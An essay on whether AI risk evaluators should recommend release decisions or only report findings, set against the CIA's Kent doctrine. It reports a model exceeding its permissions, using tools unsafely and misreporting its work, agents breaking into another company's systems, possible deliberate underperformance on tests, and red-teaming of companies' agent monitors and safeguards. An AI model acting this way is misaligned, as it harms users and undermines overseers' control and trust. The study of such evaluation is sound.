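# Whether AI risk evaluators should recommend decisions or only report findings

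## What evaluators can say, and who decides

AI risk evaluators are people or organisations that examine advanced AI models, and the safety practices of the companies that build them, and report on the risk that a model could cause serious harm. They test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user or acting outside an assigned task. A company can respond to the results by retraining the model, adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model. People in the field disagree over whether evaluators should also recommend what the company should do, including whether to release the model.

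Most tests of AI risk measure proxies for a harm rather than the harm itself, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. To find out whether a model would help with a biological attack, for example, testers check whether the model gives accurate laboratory information, or whether people plan faster with it than without it. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the harm, and it is not obvious that this should be the person who ran the test.

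### Who tests, who decides

Much of the testing takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Company teams can test a model at any point in its training, and before their colleagues use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes a 24-hour internal review that Anthropic held before making an early version widely available to its staff.

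Safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the British science department, and the United States has had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI dates from November 2023 and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations independent of the company that built the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, says the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Anthropic has begun to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

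Outside evaluators usually get a model late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model but received four; a voluntary standard in the field says that 20 are often necessary. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, allows one to two weeks for automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest work with human experts. Results can be published even later. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but published its results about two weeks after the launch, going by the dates in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini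 beş saatte* (December 2026).

The company decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion, which forms one part of the evidence. OpenAI thus separates advising from deciding but keeps both roles inside the company. Governments have not taken over this decision. NPR found no law that requires third-party evaluation, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies might keep new models from AISI.

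### Six kinds of statement

A sentence in an evaluation report can do one of six jobs, and readers easily mistake one for another. A single test result can illustrate the differences. In April 2026 AISI set Claude Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network, and the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* contains a measurement and an interpretation of it. The statements in the table rows marked "illustration" are invented.

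| Kind | Statement about Mythos Preview | Who made it | What it needs beyond the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The model completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. | AISI | (starting point) |
| Interpretation | Given access to a small, weakly defended company network, the model can attack it on its own. | AISI | A threat model |
| Risk judgment | General release would probably bring a wave of costly break-ins at small firms within a year. | Illustration | A probability and a severity of harm |
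| Threshold verdict | The model has crossed the "High" line for cyber capability. | Illustration | A line fixed in advance |
| Recommendation | Anthropic should not offer the model to the general public yet. | Illustration | A weighing of benefits against harms |
| Binding decision | Only selected partners will get the model, for defensive work. | Anthropic | Authority over the model |

A *finding*, as the word is used here, is a measurement together with its interpretation and its uncertainty.

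**Measurement.** AISI calls the simulated network "The Last Ones". The attacker's objective is to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires reconnaissance, stolen credentials and movement from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even a simple count like this needs careful interpretation. If the ten attempts count as independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and performance was still rising at that limit. A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6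 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

Readers need a threat model, an account of who attacks whom and by what route, to judge what three successes out of ten mean for real companies. AISI considered an attacker who already has access to a poorly defended network and directs the model at it, and concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking such a network autonomously. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because its test network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. AISI treated this failure as weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

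AISI has since built harder networks, and the April result no longer marks the limit of what models can do. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. This result is no easier to interpret than the April one. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists caveats including that safeguards were disabled, no human security team was present, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

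**Risk judgment.** Here the evaluator has to say how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups obtained the model and each attacked ten networks. The expected number of break-ins is the product of groups, attacks per group and success rate:

200 × 10 × 0.30 = 600

If real defences cut the success rate to 3%, the figure falls to 60. An evaluator would then subtract the break-ins that the same groups would have managed anyway. AISI's test provides evidence only about the success rate, and only for a simulated network. Two evaluators could accept every number AISI published and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the danger. AISI had acknowledged in its earlier essay that evaluators cannot turn results into assessments of risk without rigorous risk modelling.

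The dispute that followed the launch of Mythos Preview was about this gap. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. That is a fair objection to a confident forecast of disaster, but it is not evidence against the measurement. A quiet period after one launch is also weak evidence about the risk of rare, severe events.

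Companies make risk judgments about their own models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber-attacks and other dangers. Anthropic judged, though with "substantial uncertainty", that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. It acknowledged that its overall conclusion involved judgment calls, because the model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests.

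A **threshold verdict** says whether a model is over a line that someone drew beforehand. The line must be worded exactly, but the verdict does not strictly require a new estimate of probability, because whoever drew the line has already decided how much capability is too much. OpenAI counts a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or if it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI wrote this definition for its own models, so applying it to Mythos Preview is only an exercise. AISI's April result would not meet the first condition, because the simulated network was weakly defended. But Anthropic reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which bears on the second condition. Meeting either condition is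 enough, so the verdict would probably be "High" on the basis of Anthropic's report.

AISI wrote in its early essay that it hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. In its post on Mythos Preview, AISI does not judge whether the results crossed one.

A verdict also doesn't settle what happens to the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, kept Mythos Preview from general release and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk, had not required this.

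To recommend what Anthropic should do, an evaluator would have to weigh the harm a model could cause against what people lose if it isn't released. The skill that lets Mythos Preview break into a network also lets a defender find the flaw before an attacker does. The evaluator would therefore need facts that no attack simulation produces, such as how fast software makers can fix flaws and how soon a rival will release a similar model, and would have to judge how much risk the benefit justifies. The narrowest recommendation is a go/no-go judgment on whether to release the model.

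AISI does make some recommendations. In the same post, it urged organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep logs, but it gave the model's developer no advice about releasing it. After the December tests, the advice to organisations came from the National Cyber Security Centre, another British government body. Its deputy technology chief urged them to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI does advise developers, but in general terms rather than about what one company should do with a particular model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need, though AISI says it does not want to mandate them.

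**Binding decision.** A recommendation becomes a decision only when it comes from someone who can carry it out. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It had let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model and had used their results in its risk assessment. But it explained the decision by citing the large increase in cyber capability seen in its own testing.

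### A company deciding on its own tests

OpenAI explained its decision to shelve a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, entirely by its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal testing. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original press report did not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done.

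Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to the user. Jain also described a trade-off between laziness, where a model stops to ask at every obstacle, and exceeding its authority because it never stops. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

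OpenAI measured the behaviour, interpreted it, set the threshold, weighed persistence against obedience and made the decision. This is evidence against the idea that a company will hold a model back only when an outsider tells it to, but it is only one case, and it followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Without the names of the two evaluations or the threshold, outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short, or whether a slightly better score would have led to its release.

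An outside evaluator with the same access could have published the rate at which the model exceeded its instructions. It could also have estimated the harm, said whether the model met OpenAI's bar, or advised against the launch, but it would have had no authority to stop it. AISI went as far as interpretation with Mythos Preview and said nothing about release. The question is at which of six steps an outside evaluator should stop: measurement, interpretation, risk judgment, threshold verdict, recommendation or binding decision.

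## The intelligence rule that analysts inform and do not prescribe

Under a long-standing rule, American intelligence analysts tell policymakers what is happening abroad and what is likely to happen next, but leave the choice of policy to them. In *Basic Truths for Policymakers and Intelligence Officers*, McLaughlin (2009), a former acting director of the CIA, wrote that the analyst's job is to determine "what things mean, not what to do about them". He added that many other countries do not expect this restraint of their intelligence officers.

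The rule forbids analysts to make recommendations, but they may do more than report findings. An intelligence estimate usually includes a judgment of how likely an event is. Sherman Kent, who did most to establish the rule, took "probable" to mean odds of three to one. Analysts may also describe what would follow from each of several policies, as long as they don't say which is best.

### Kent's doctrine

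Kent was a Yale historian who worked in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency of the Second World War. In 1945 the government moved the branch to the State Department, which divided the researchers among its regional policy offices. Kent resigned in protest. He then wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), partly to argue against this kind of arrangement, and ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, by Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who had served under Kent, gives the fullest short account of the doctrine.

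In Kent's scheme, intelligence serves the "doers", the officials who set objectives, draft policy, make plans and carry out operations. Analysts do none of these things themselves. They keep the doers informed and point out any "stubborn fact" the doers may be neglecting. If asked, they also examine alternative courses of action, but "without indicating choice".

The CIA's *The Content of Intelligence*, an abridgement of Kent's book for training recruits, divides work on a policy problem into an exhaustive study of the situation and then an impartial study of every possible solution. Kent knew that analysts could covertly recommend an option in the second stage by making it look far better than the rest. He complained that British wartime intelligence could always prove that Europe had a "soft underbelly" and that every other way in was granite. He accepted this risk because he thought it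 would be more dangerous for policymakers to exclude intelligence from their discussions altogether.

Kent wanted analysts to have their own organisation because he thought working under policymakers would slant their judgment. He argued that people who have to get something done soon settle on a preferred course, often before they know the relevant facts. Their preference hardens into a "position", which becomes policy once they have defended it against opponents for long enough. Analysts who report to them will sooner or later defend that policy too. Kent thought good administration could reduce the other drawbacks of this arrangement, such as a flood of trivial questions, but he saw no administrative cure for slanted judgment.

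Kent took his remedy from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted the people who investigate and the people who act to have different heads and, if possible, separate funds, with no stake in each other's success. Kent claimed that control by policymakers would make analysts less impartial, not that separation would make them fully impartial. Even independent analysts had split into camps over aid to China and over the rival resistance movements in Yugoslavia, though they had much the same material.

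Many policymakers also wanted the separation. According to *Intelligence and Policymaking* (Gomez, 2023), officials in the CIA's early years often felt that anyone who thought about policy options would pick the facts that supported the option they preferred.

Kent admitted that separation had a drawback. Analysts who don't know what policymakers are trying to do will answer the wrong questions, and Kent called intelligence that policymakers ignore "useless". He thought being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. The training abridgement of his book calls excessive distance the "lesser danger", but this is probably an error, because Davis and Gomez both report that the book treats it as the greater one. Some recruits may therefore have learned the opposite of what Kent wrote. His compromise was to keep the intelligence and policy organisations separate but have their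 members talk constantly.

### Kendall's reply

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the Latin American branch of the CIA and its forerunner, reviewed Kent's book in *The Function of Intelligence* (1949). He agreed with Kent that analysts needed guidance from policymakers and were not getting it. In Davis's reading, Kendall thought policymakers would never give it unless analysts offered more than Kent allowed.

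Kendall's main complaint was that, after the surprise at Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had come to treat the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, and the analyst's job as reading it out. But a government wants to change what happens, so it needs to know which parts of a situation it can influence, and how.

He illustrated the difference with Charles de Gaulle, who had resigned as head of the French government in 1946 and was leading an opposition movement. An "absolute" prediction would be that de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. A "contingent" prediction would list the factors that determine whether and when he does, and explain how outsiders could influence each one.

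In the notation of probability, an absolute prediction gives P(E), the chance of an event E. A contingent prediction gives P(E | a), the chance of the event if the government takes action a, for each action it might take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official in 1949 would rather keep de Gaulle out of power and receives this analysis:

| American action | Chance that de Gaulle takes power within a year |
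|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A loan to the governing coalition | 35% |
| Public criticism of de Gaulle | 60% |

The loan lowers the chance by 15 percentage points. Whether it is worth making depends on two further quantities: L, the loss the official expects if de Gaulle takes power, and C, the full cost of the loan. The official should make the loan if

0.15 × L > C

If the loan costs $300 million, L has to exceed $2 billion. The analyst has supplied the 0.15 but not L or C, and so has not recommended anything. Kendall's proposal is therefore compatible, at least in this case, with the rule that analysts do not prescribe.

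The last row is harder to report without giving advice. Public criticism has a downside of its own and makes the unwanted event more likely, so an official who wants to keep de Gaulle out has no reason to choose it, whatever the values of L and C. An analyst who reports that row has in effect advised against the policy. Analysts can make contingent predictions without giving advice only when the decision-maker still faces a real trade-off.

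Kendall also objected that Kent's analysts had to stop their research at the "3-mile limit", the edge of American waters. Their reports never considered any American policy except the one already in force. This is a serious objection if the aim is contingent prediction, because nobody can estimate how France would respond to an American loan without assuming that the loan is made.

Davis doubts that Kent and Kendall ever had a real debate. Kent had thanked Kendall for reading the manuscript, but he did not respond to the review in his later writing. Few people in Washington seem to have shared Kendall's view. Kendall wanted analysts to address "politically responsible" leaders, apparently including members of Congress, rather than the career officials who planned policy. At the time, this would have been a large change in whom the CIA worked for.

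### Kent's second thoughts

During his years at the CIA, Kent grew more worried about analysts getting close to policymakers. He warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown", meaning to policymakers' offices in Washington, would become advocates and serve power rather than truth. In a 1965 essay he wrote that analysts have three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He thought that analysts who put influence first risked becoming "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that", and that they might gain influence by putting knowledge and credibility first instead.

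After he retired, Kent came to think that the relationship between analysts and policymakers failed in opposite ways in two kinds of work. Davis reconstructed this more complicated view in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, using handwritten lecture notes from the early 1970s.

Analysts and policymakers were too distant from each other when analysts warned of a coming crisis. Kent considered a warning complete only when the policymaker had heard it, believed it and acted on it, even if only by calling a meeting. Analysts dread missing an important event, so they warn too often. Policymakers know this, and they also know that acting on a warning takes a lot of officials' time. Kent estimated that even a minor crisis in a small country would occupy perhaps 100 officials. Policymakers therefore discount the warnings they hear. Kent suggested only that analysts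 warn less often, that policymakers try not to start ignoring warnings, and that the two groups talk more.

Analysts and policymakers could be too close when analysts judged what an adversary intended. Kent's best example was his own office's estimate in September 1962 that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were found, the government's four leading advisers on the Soviet Union all told Kent they had believed the estimate. Analysts and policymakers shared an assumption about Soviet caution, so neither group could correct the other.

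Former intelligence officer Zachery Tyson Brown draws the opposite lesson from the same failure in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (2020). He argues that Kent's analysts kept so far from policy that they did not grasp how threatening American missiles in Turkey looked to Moscow. Closer contact might have helped, but the four advisers worked much nearer to policy and made the same mistake, which suggests that contact alone would not have been enough.

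### From distance to service

Robert Gates ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986 and pushed analysts back towards working closely with policymakers. He had served on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, and he remarked that CIA analysts understood every government in the world except their own. He wanted each assessment to explain what its judgments implied for American policy, and preferably to identify an opportunity or a threat for the officials reading it. He said analysts should be "down in the trenches with the policymakers", but many analysts resisted. Davis was teaching a course for experienced analysts at the time, and his students regularly cited Kent against Gates, although Kent had also told analysts in 1949 to seek guidance from policymakers.

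The approach that grew out of this is called opportunity analysis. Davis became one of its main advocates inside the CIA, though he credited the idea to Roy Godson, who coordinated a group of intelligence scholars. Davis, in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, describes it as helping policymakers identify four things:

- openings to advance American interests, by diplomacy, force, economic pressure or covert action;
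- weaknesses of foreign leaders, parties and movements;
- factors that the United States can influence;
- the likely effects of particular American actions on foreign societies.

The third and fourth items are the same as Kendall's contingent predictions. Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1990s, compared the analyst to a football scout, who studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can devise a game plan. During the game, the scout sits in the stands and reports weaknesses as they appear, but the coach chooses the plays.

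McLaughlin firmly states the rule against prescribing, but he sees no conflict between it and saying what concession would bring one side of a war to compromise. He thinks this is "perfectly legitimate" if the analyst can tell. The analyst would normally describe how that side would react to a range of American actions. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), a guide to half a century of articles on the subject, calls the line between relevance and policy advocacy "often hazy and subjective".

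Several reviews of American intelligence in the 1990s found that analysts were still too remote from policymakers. The Brown Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 1996 that analysts were in greater danger of being irrelevant than of being politicised. It quoted with approval a witness who said that an analyst in no danger of being politicised was probably not doing the job. The witness was Davis, so his account of these reviews is a participant's.

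Gomez, a former intelligence officer, goes further and proposes placing analysts inside policy offices at every level. He cites studies that found policymakers seldom put overt pressure on analysts to change their conclusions, and he adds that keeping analysts at a distance can't stop policymakers from distorting a report after they receive it. The studies are weaker evidence for his proposal than they seem, because the separation he wants to relax may be one reason such pressure was rare. Gomez argues that analysts' habit of objectivity is now strong enough to survive the change.

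His account also separates two principles that people often treat as one: policymakers should not steer what analysts conclude, and analysts should not offer policy solutions. An organisation could keep either without the other, since an independent body can recommend a policy and an analyst in a minister's office can decline to.

The current American standards borrow from both Kent and Kendall. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. Analysts may not shape an assessment to promote a particular policy. They must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. The directive also defines probability terms, so "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80%. These rules are Kent's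 doctrine with more exact instructions. But analysts must also address the implications of what they report, including factors that affect opportunities for action, which is close to what Kendall wanted.

In *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, John Mohr (2023), an analyst with 19 years' experience, writes that the standards keep analysts out of the policymakers' "decision-making lane" and give them some independence in return. A military officer once told him that they needed to "sing from the same sheet of music", meaning that the analysis should suit the officer's objectives. Mohr politely refused. As the exchange shows, analysts who stay out of decisions hope that policymakers will not interfere with their analysis.

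### An estimate that recommended nothing

In December 2007 the US government published the main judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Such estimates give the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. The analysts stated their conclusions without recommending a policy. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007.

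The estimate still had a large effect. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that it tied his hands on military action, because he could not see how he would explain attacking the nuclear facilities of a country that, according to his own intelligence agencies, had no active weapons programme. His account is good evidence that the estimate made an attack harder to justify, but it does not show that he would otherwise have ordered one. Diplomatic pressure on Iran continued, and the UN Security Council adopted further sanctions in March 2008.

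Some of the effect came from choices about presentation. In a footnote, the analysts limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and secret work on uranium. Iran was still openly enriching uranium, which could eventually have given it the material for a bomb. The analysts also reported this, but they opened with the halt. The same facts would have given a different impression if the enrichment had come first. Analysts who follow a rule against recommendations still have to choose which true statement to put first.

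The estimate also contained a contingent prediction of the kind Kendall had asked for. The analysts thought that Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure, and that some combination of pressure and inducements might persuade its leaders to extend the halt, though it was difficult to say which combination. Policymakers learned that Iran could be influenced but had to work out how to do it themselves.

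Findings can also push policy towards confrontation. McLaughlin writes that this happened with North Korea after American intelligence concluded in late 2002 that its government was assembling material for a secret uranium enrichment programme. He does not think such influence breaks the rule, since analysts are expected to inform a debate and then step aside when policymakers decide.

### The removals of 2025

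Events in 2025 were a harder test of whether staying out of policy protects analysts. In March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, claiming that the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council, the successor to Kent's office, concluded that the government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The assessment became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

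Gabbard's office presented the dismissals as part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence, not as a response to the assessment. The New York Times later reported emails in which her chief of staff had asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The emails are evidence of pressure on the analysis, but they do not establish why Gabbard dismissed the two officials. Together with the timing, they make retaliation a reasonable suspicion.

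There is less evidence about the reasons for a third removal. In June 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency made a preliminary, low-confidence estimate that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. This contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated the sites. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence and gave no detailed public explanation. Hegseth also dismissed two other senior officers at the same time, neither of whom ran an intelligence agency, so the estimate cannot explain all three dismissals.

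Neither the Venezuela assessment nor the Iran estimate contained a recommendation to the president. Both contradicted his public statements, and his claim about Venezuela was part of his legal grounds for acting. Whatever the motives for the dismissals, avoiding recommendations did not keep these officials in their jobs.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule makes sense under three conditions, and how far it carries over to AI evaluators depends partly on whether AI companies meet them.

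**The decision-maker has to answer for the result.** Kent noticed that policymakers distrust advice from people who will not suffer if it is wrong, and he thought the people responsible for a decision should make it. In the American system, the president answers to voters, and Congress can question both the president and the agencies. Davis counts the trust of Congress among the benefits of independent analysis, since it gives a finding a second audience if the first ignores it. Where nobody can hold the decision-maker to account, an analyst who only reports a danger may be leaving the choice to someone who can ignore the danger without penalty.

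**The decision-maker has to know more than the analyst about goals and costs.** These are the L and C of the de Gaulle example. An intelligence analyst may know French politics better than anyone in Washington and still not know what else the government could do with $300 million, or what it has promised its allies. Davis accepts that analysts often don't fully know their own government's intentions. This is a good reason for analysts to be modest about policy, but it has little force when one option is worse in every respect, or when the analyst understands the costs as well as the policymaker does. It also assumes that the policymaker's goals are the right ones to serve, which in a democracy they are because the policymaker was elected or was appointed by someone who was.

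**The analyst's post has to be secure.** Lippmann wanted investigators to have separate heads and separate funds so that they could report bad news without risking their careers. The United States gave its analysts their own agencies, but the president appoints the agency heads and can dismiss them. The 2025 removals exposed this weakness. An analyst who can lose a job over a finding gets less protection in return for keeping quiet about policy. Recommending would be no safer, since advice would give an angry superior another reason to dismiss the analyst. Security therefore has to come from something other than the rule, such as fixed terms, independent funding or a legislature willing to object.

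## The case for reporting findings only

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has worked under a rule much like the intelligence analysts' since it was founded. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", would not be responsible for release decisions and was not a regulator. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated these points and explained that safety testing was a young science with "virtually no established standards of best practice", so its tests could not comprehensively assess a model's safety. It called itself a "secondary check" and hoped that its results would give governments and companies early warning of dangers.

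AISI kept to this role in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which summarises two years of tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Trends Report makes no policy recommendations, does not predict the future and does not assess the real-world risks that AI poses today. AISI only measured and interpreted, whereas Kent's analysts could estimate how likely an event was.

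### What changed in 2026

AISI now advises developers more freely than it did, though it has not published advice on whether to release a particular model. In its 2024 essay on early lessons, it declined to offer "robust recommendations" even on how to run an evaluation. In October 2026 it listed urgent practices for developers, explaining that risks now emerge during a model's development and suggesting that the practices could later inform formal technical standards.

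Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, took a similar step four days later. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the center published with two security agencies. Under these practices, companies should assess the risks before a training run, test or deployment, and start only when their own leadership is satisfied. Both bodies advise companies on managing risk but leave the decision to the company.

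Public statements don't reveal everything the AI Security Institute (AISI) tells companies. Its *About* page mentions supporting companies' "safety-related decisions". Xander Davies leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, he says that when his team shares a problem with a company, "They try to fix it, report something back to us". If testers show a company a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of its model, they hardly need to add that the company should fix it.

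British politicians have so far kept the same division of labour. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which listed the lack of power to restrict or halt a release among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. But the committee described AISI as "not a regulator" and wrote that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

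### Two international mandates

After the first AI safety summit, in 2023, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. The government specified that the report would summarise existing research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* gives the report's aim as a shared international baseline for understanding AI safety. The drafting team draws on the expertise of 30 countries, the UN and the EU, and the institute provides the secretariat.

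The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. In the founding resolution, it asked the panel's forty members for a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

These mandates exclude recommendations because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on a summary of the research, and a recommendation could easily break that agreement. This reason does not apply to most evaluators. An evaluator who tests one model for one company does not need the consent of thirty governments, so the case for reporting only findings in that setting has to rest on other arguments.

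### Tests cannot show that a capability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a model's success on a test sets a lower bound on its capabilities. Evaluators have no comparable way to set an upper bound, because more training, better software around the model or a new way of prompting it may let it pass a test it had failed.

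Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo. In an early benchmark, the model exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them within several attempts.

A confidence interval would not have prevented the mistake. If the first test had used 100 flaws, five successes would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, and 71% is far outside it. The interval allows for chance variation in the results but not for testers who fail to bring out the model's full ability. This problem has persisted since then. The AI Security Institute reported on its blog in 2026 that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent can use changes its measured capability.

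Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for models that might pursue their own aims. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better than likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. A model acting against its developers might use abilities that no human tester had found, or might have failed the tests on purpose.

According to the argument for restraint, an evaluator who recommends release must believe that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards will contain them. Failing to find dangerous capabilities does not justify the first belief, and failing to break the safeguards does not justify the second, since a more skilful attacker might succeed. AISI made a milder version of this argument in 2024, when it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluators to certify a model as safe. This suggests that they might be able to do so one day. Barnett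 and Thiergart think that no amount of testing will solve the problem as long as evaluators judge capabilities by observed behaviour.

But the argument rules out only the "go" in a go/no-go judgment. An evaluator who has found a dangerous capability already has the lower bound needed to advise against release. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken", and that worrying results can help build support for restricting some kinds of AI development until developers have better arguments for safety. They are more cautious than AISI about what tests can prove, and this leads them towards stronger advice. AISI has also begun to identify capabilities that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk".

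However, if an evaluator advised only against release, then once it had objected to a few models, people would take its silence about the next one as approval, even if the testers had run out of time.

### Evaluators see only part of the decision

A release decision depends on benefits, safeguards and alternatives as well as on the capabilities that tests measure. Evaluators who run only capability tests therefore lack part of what the decision requires, just as Kendall's analyst did not know what a loan was worth to the government. The AI Safety Institute pointed out in its 2024 essay that risk is hard to assess by testing an AI system alone, because the risk also depends on factors outside the system. For example, the institute did not know whether attackers or defenders would adopt new AI capabilities faster.

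This argument is good against an evaluator who has run one set of tests and then announces what the company should do, but weaker against the larger evaluators, who now have information about much more than capabilities.

AISI measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, that time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside each company. They found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems.

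A company may argue that holding a model back is pointless because a rival will soon release something similar. An evaluator who tests many companies' models is well placed to check this. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap gives a rough idea of how long holding a model back would delay the spread of similar capabilities.

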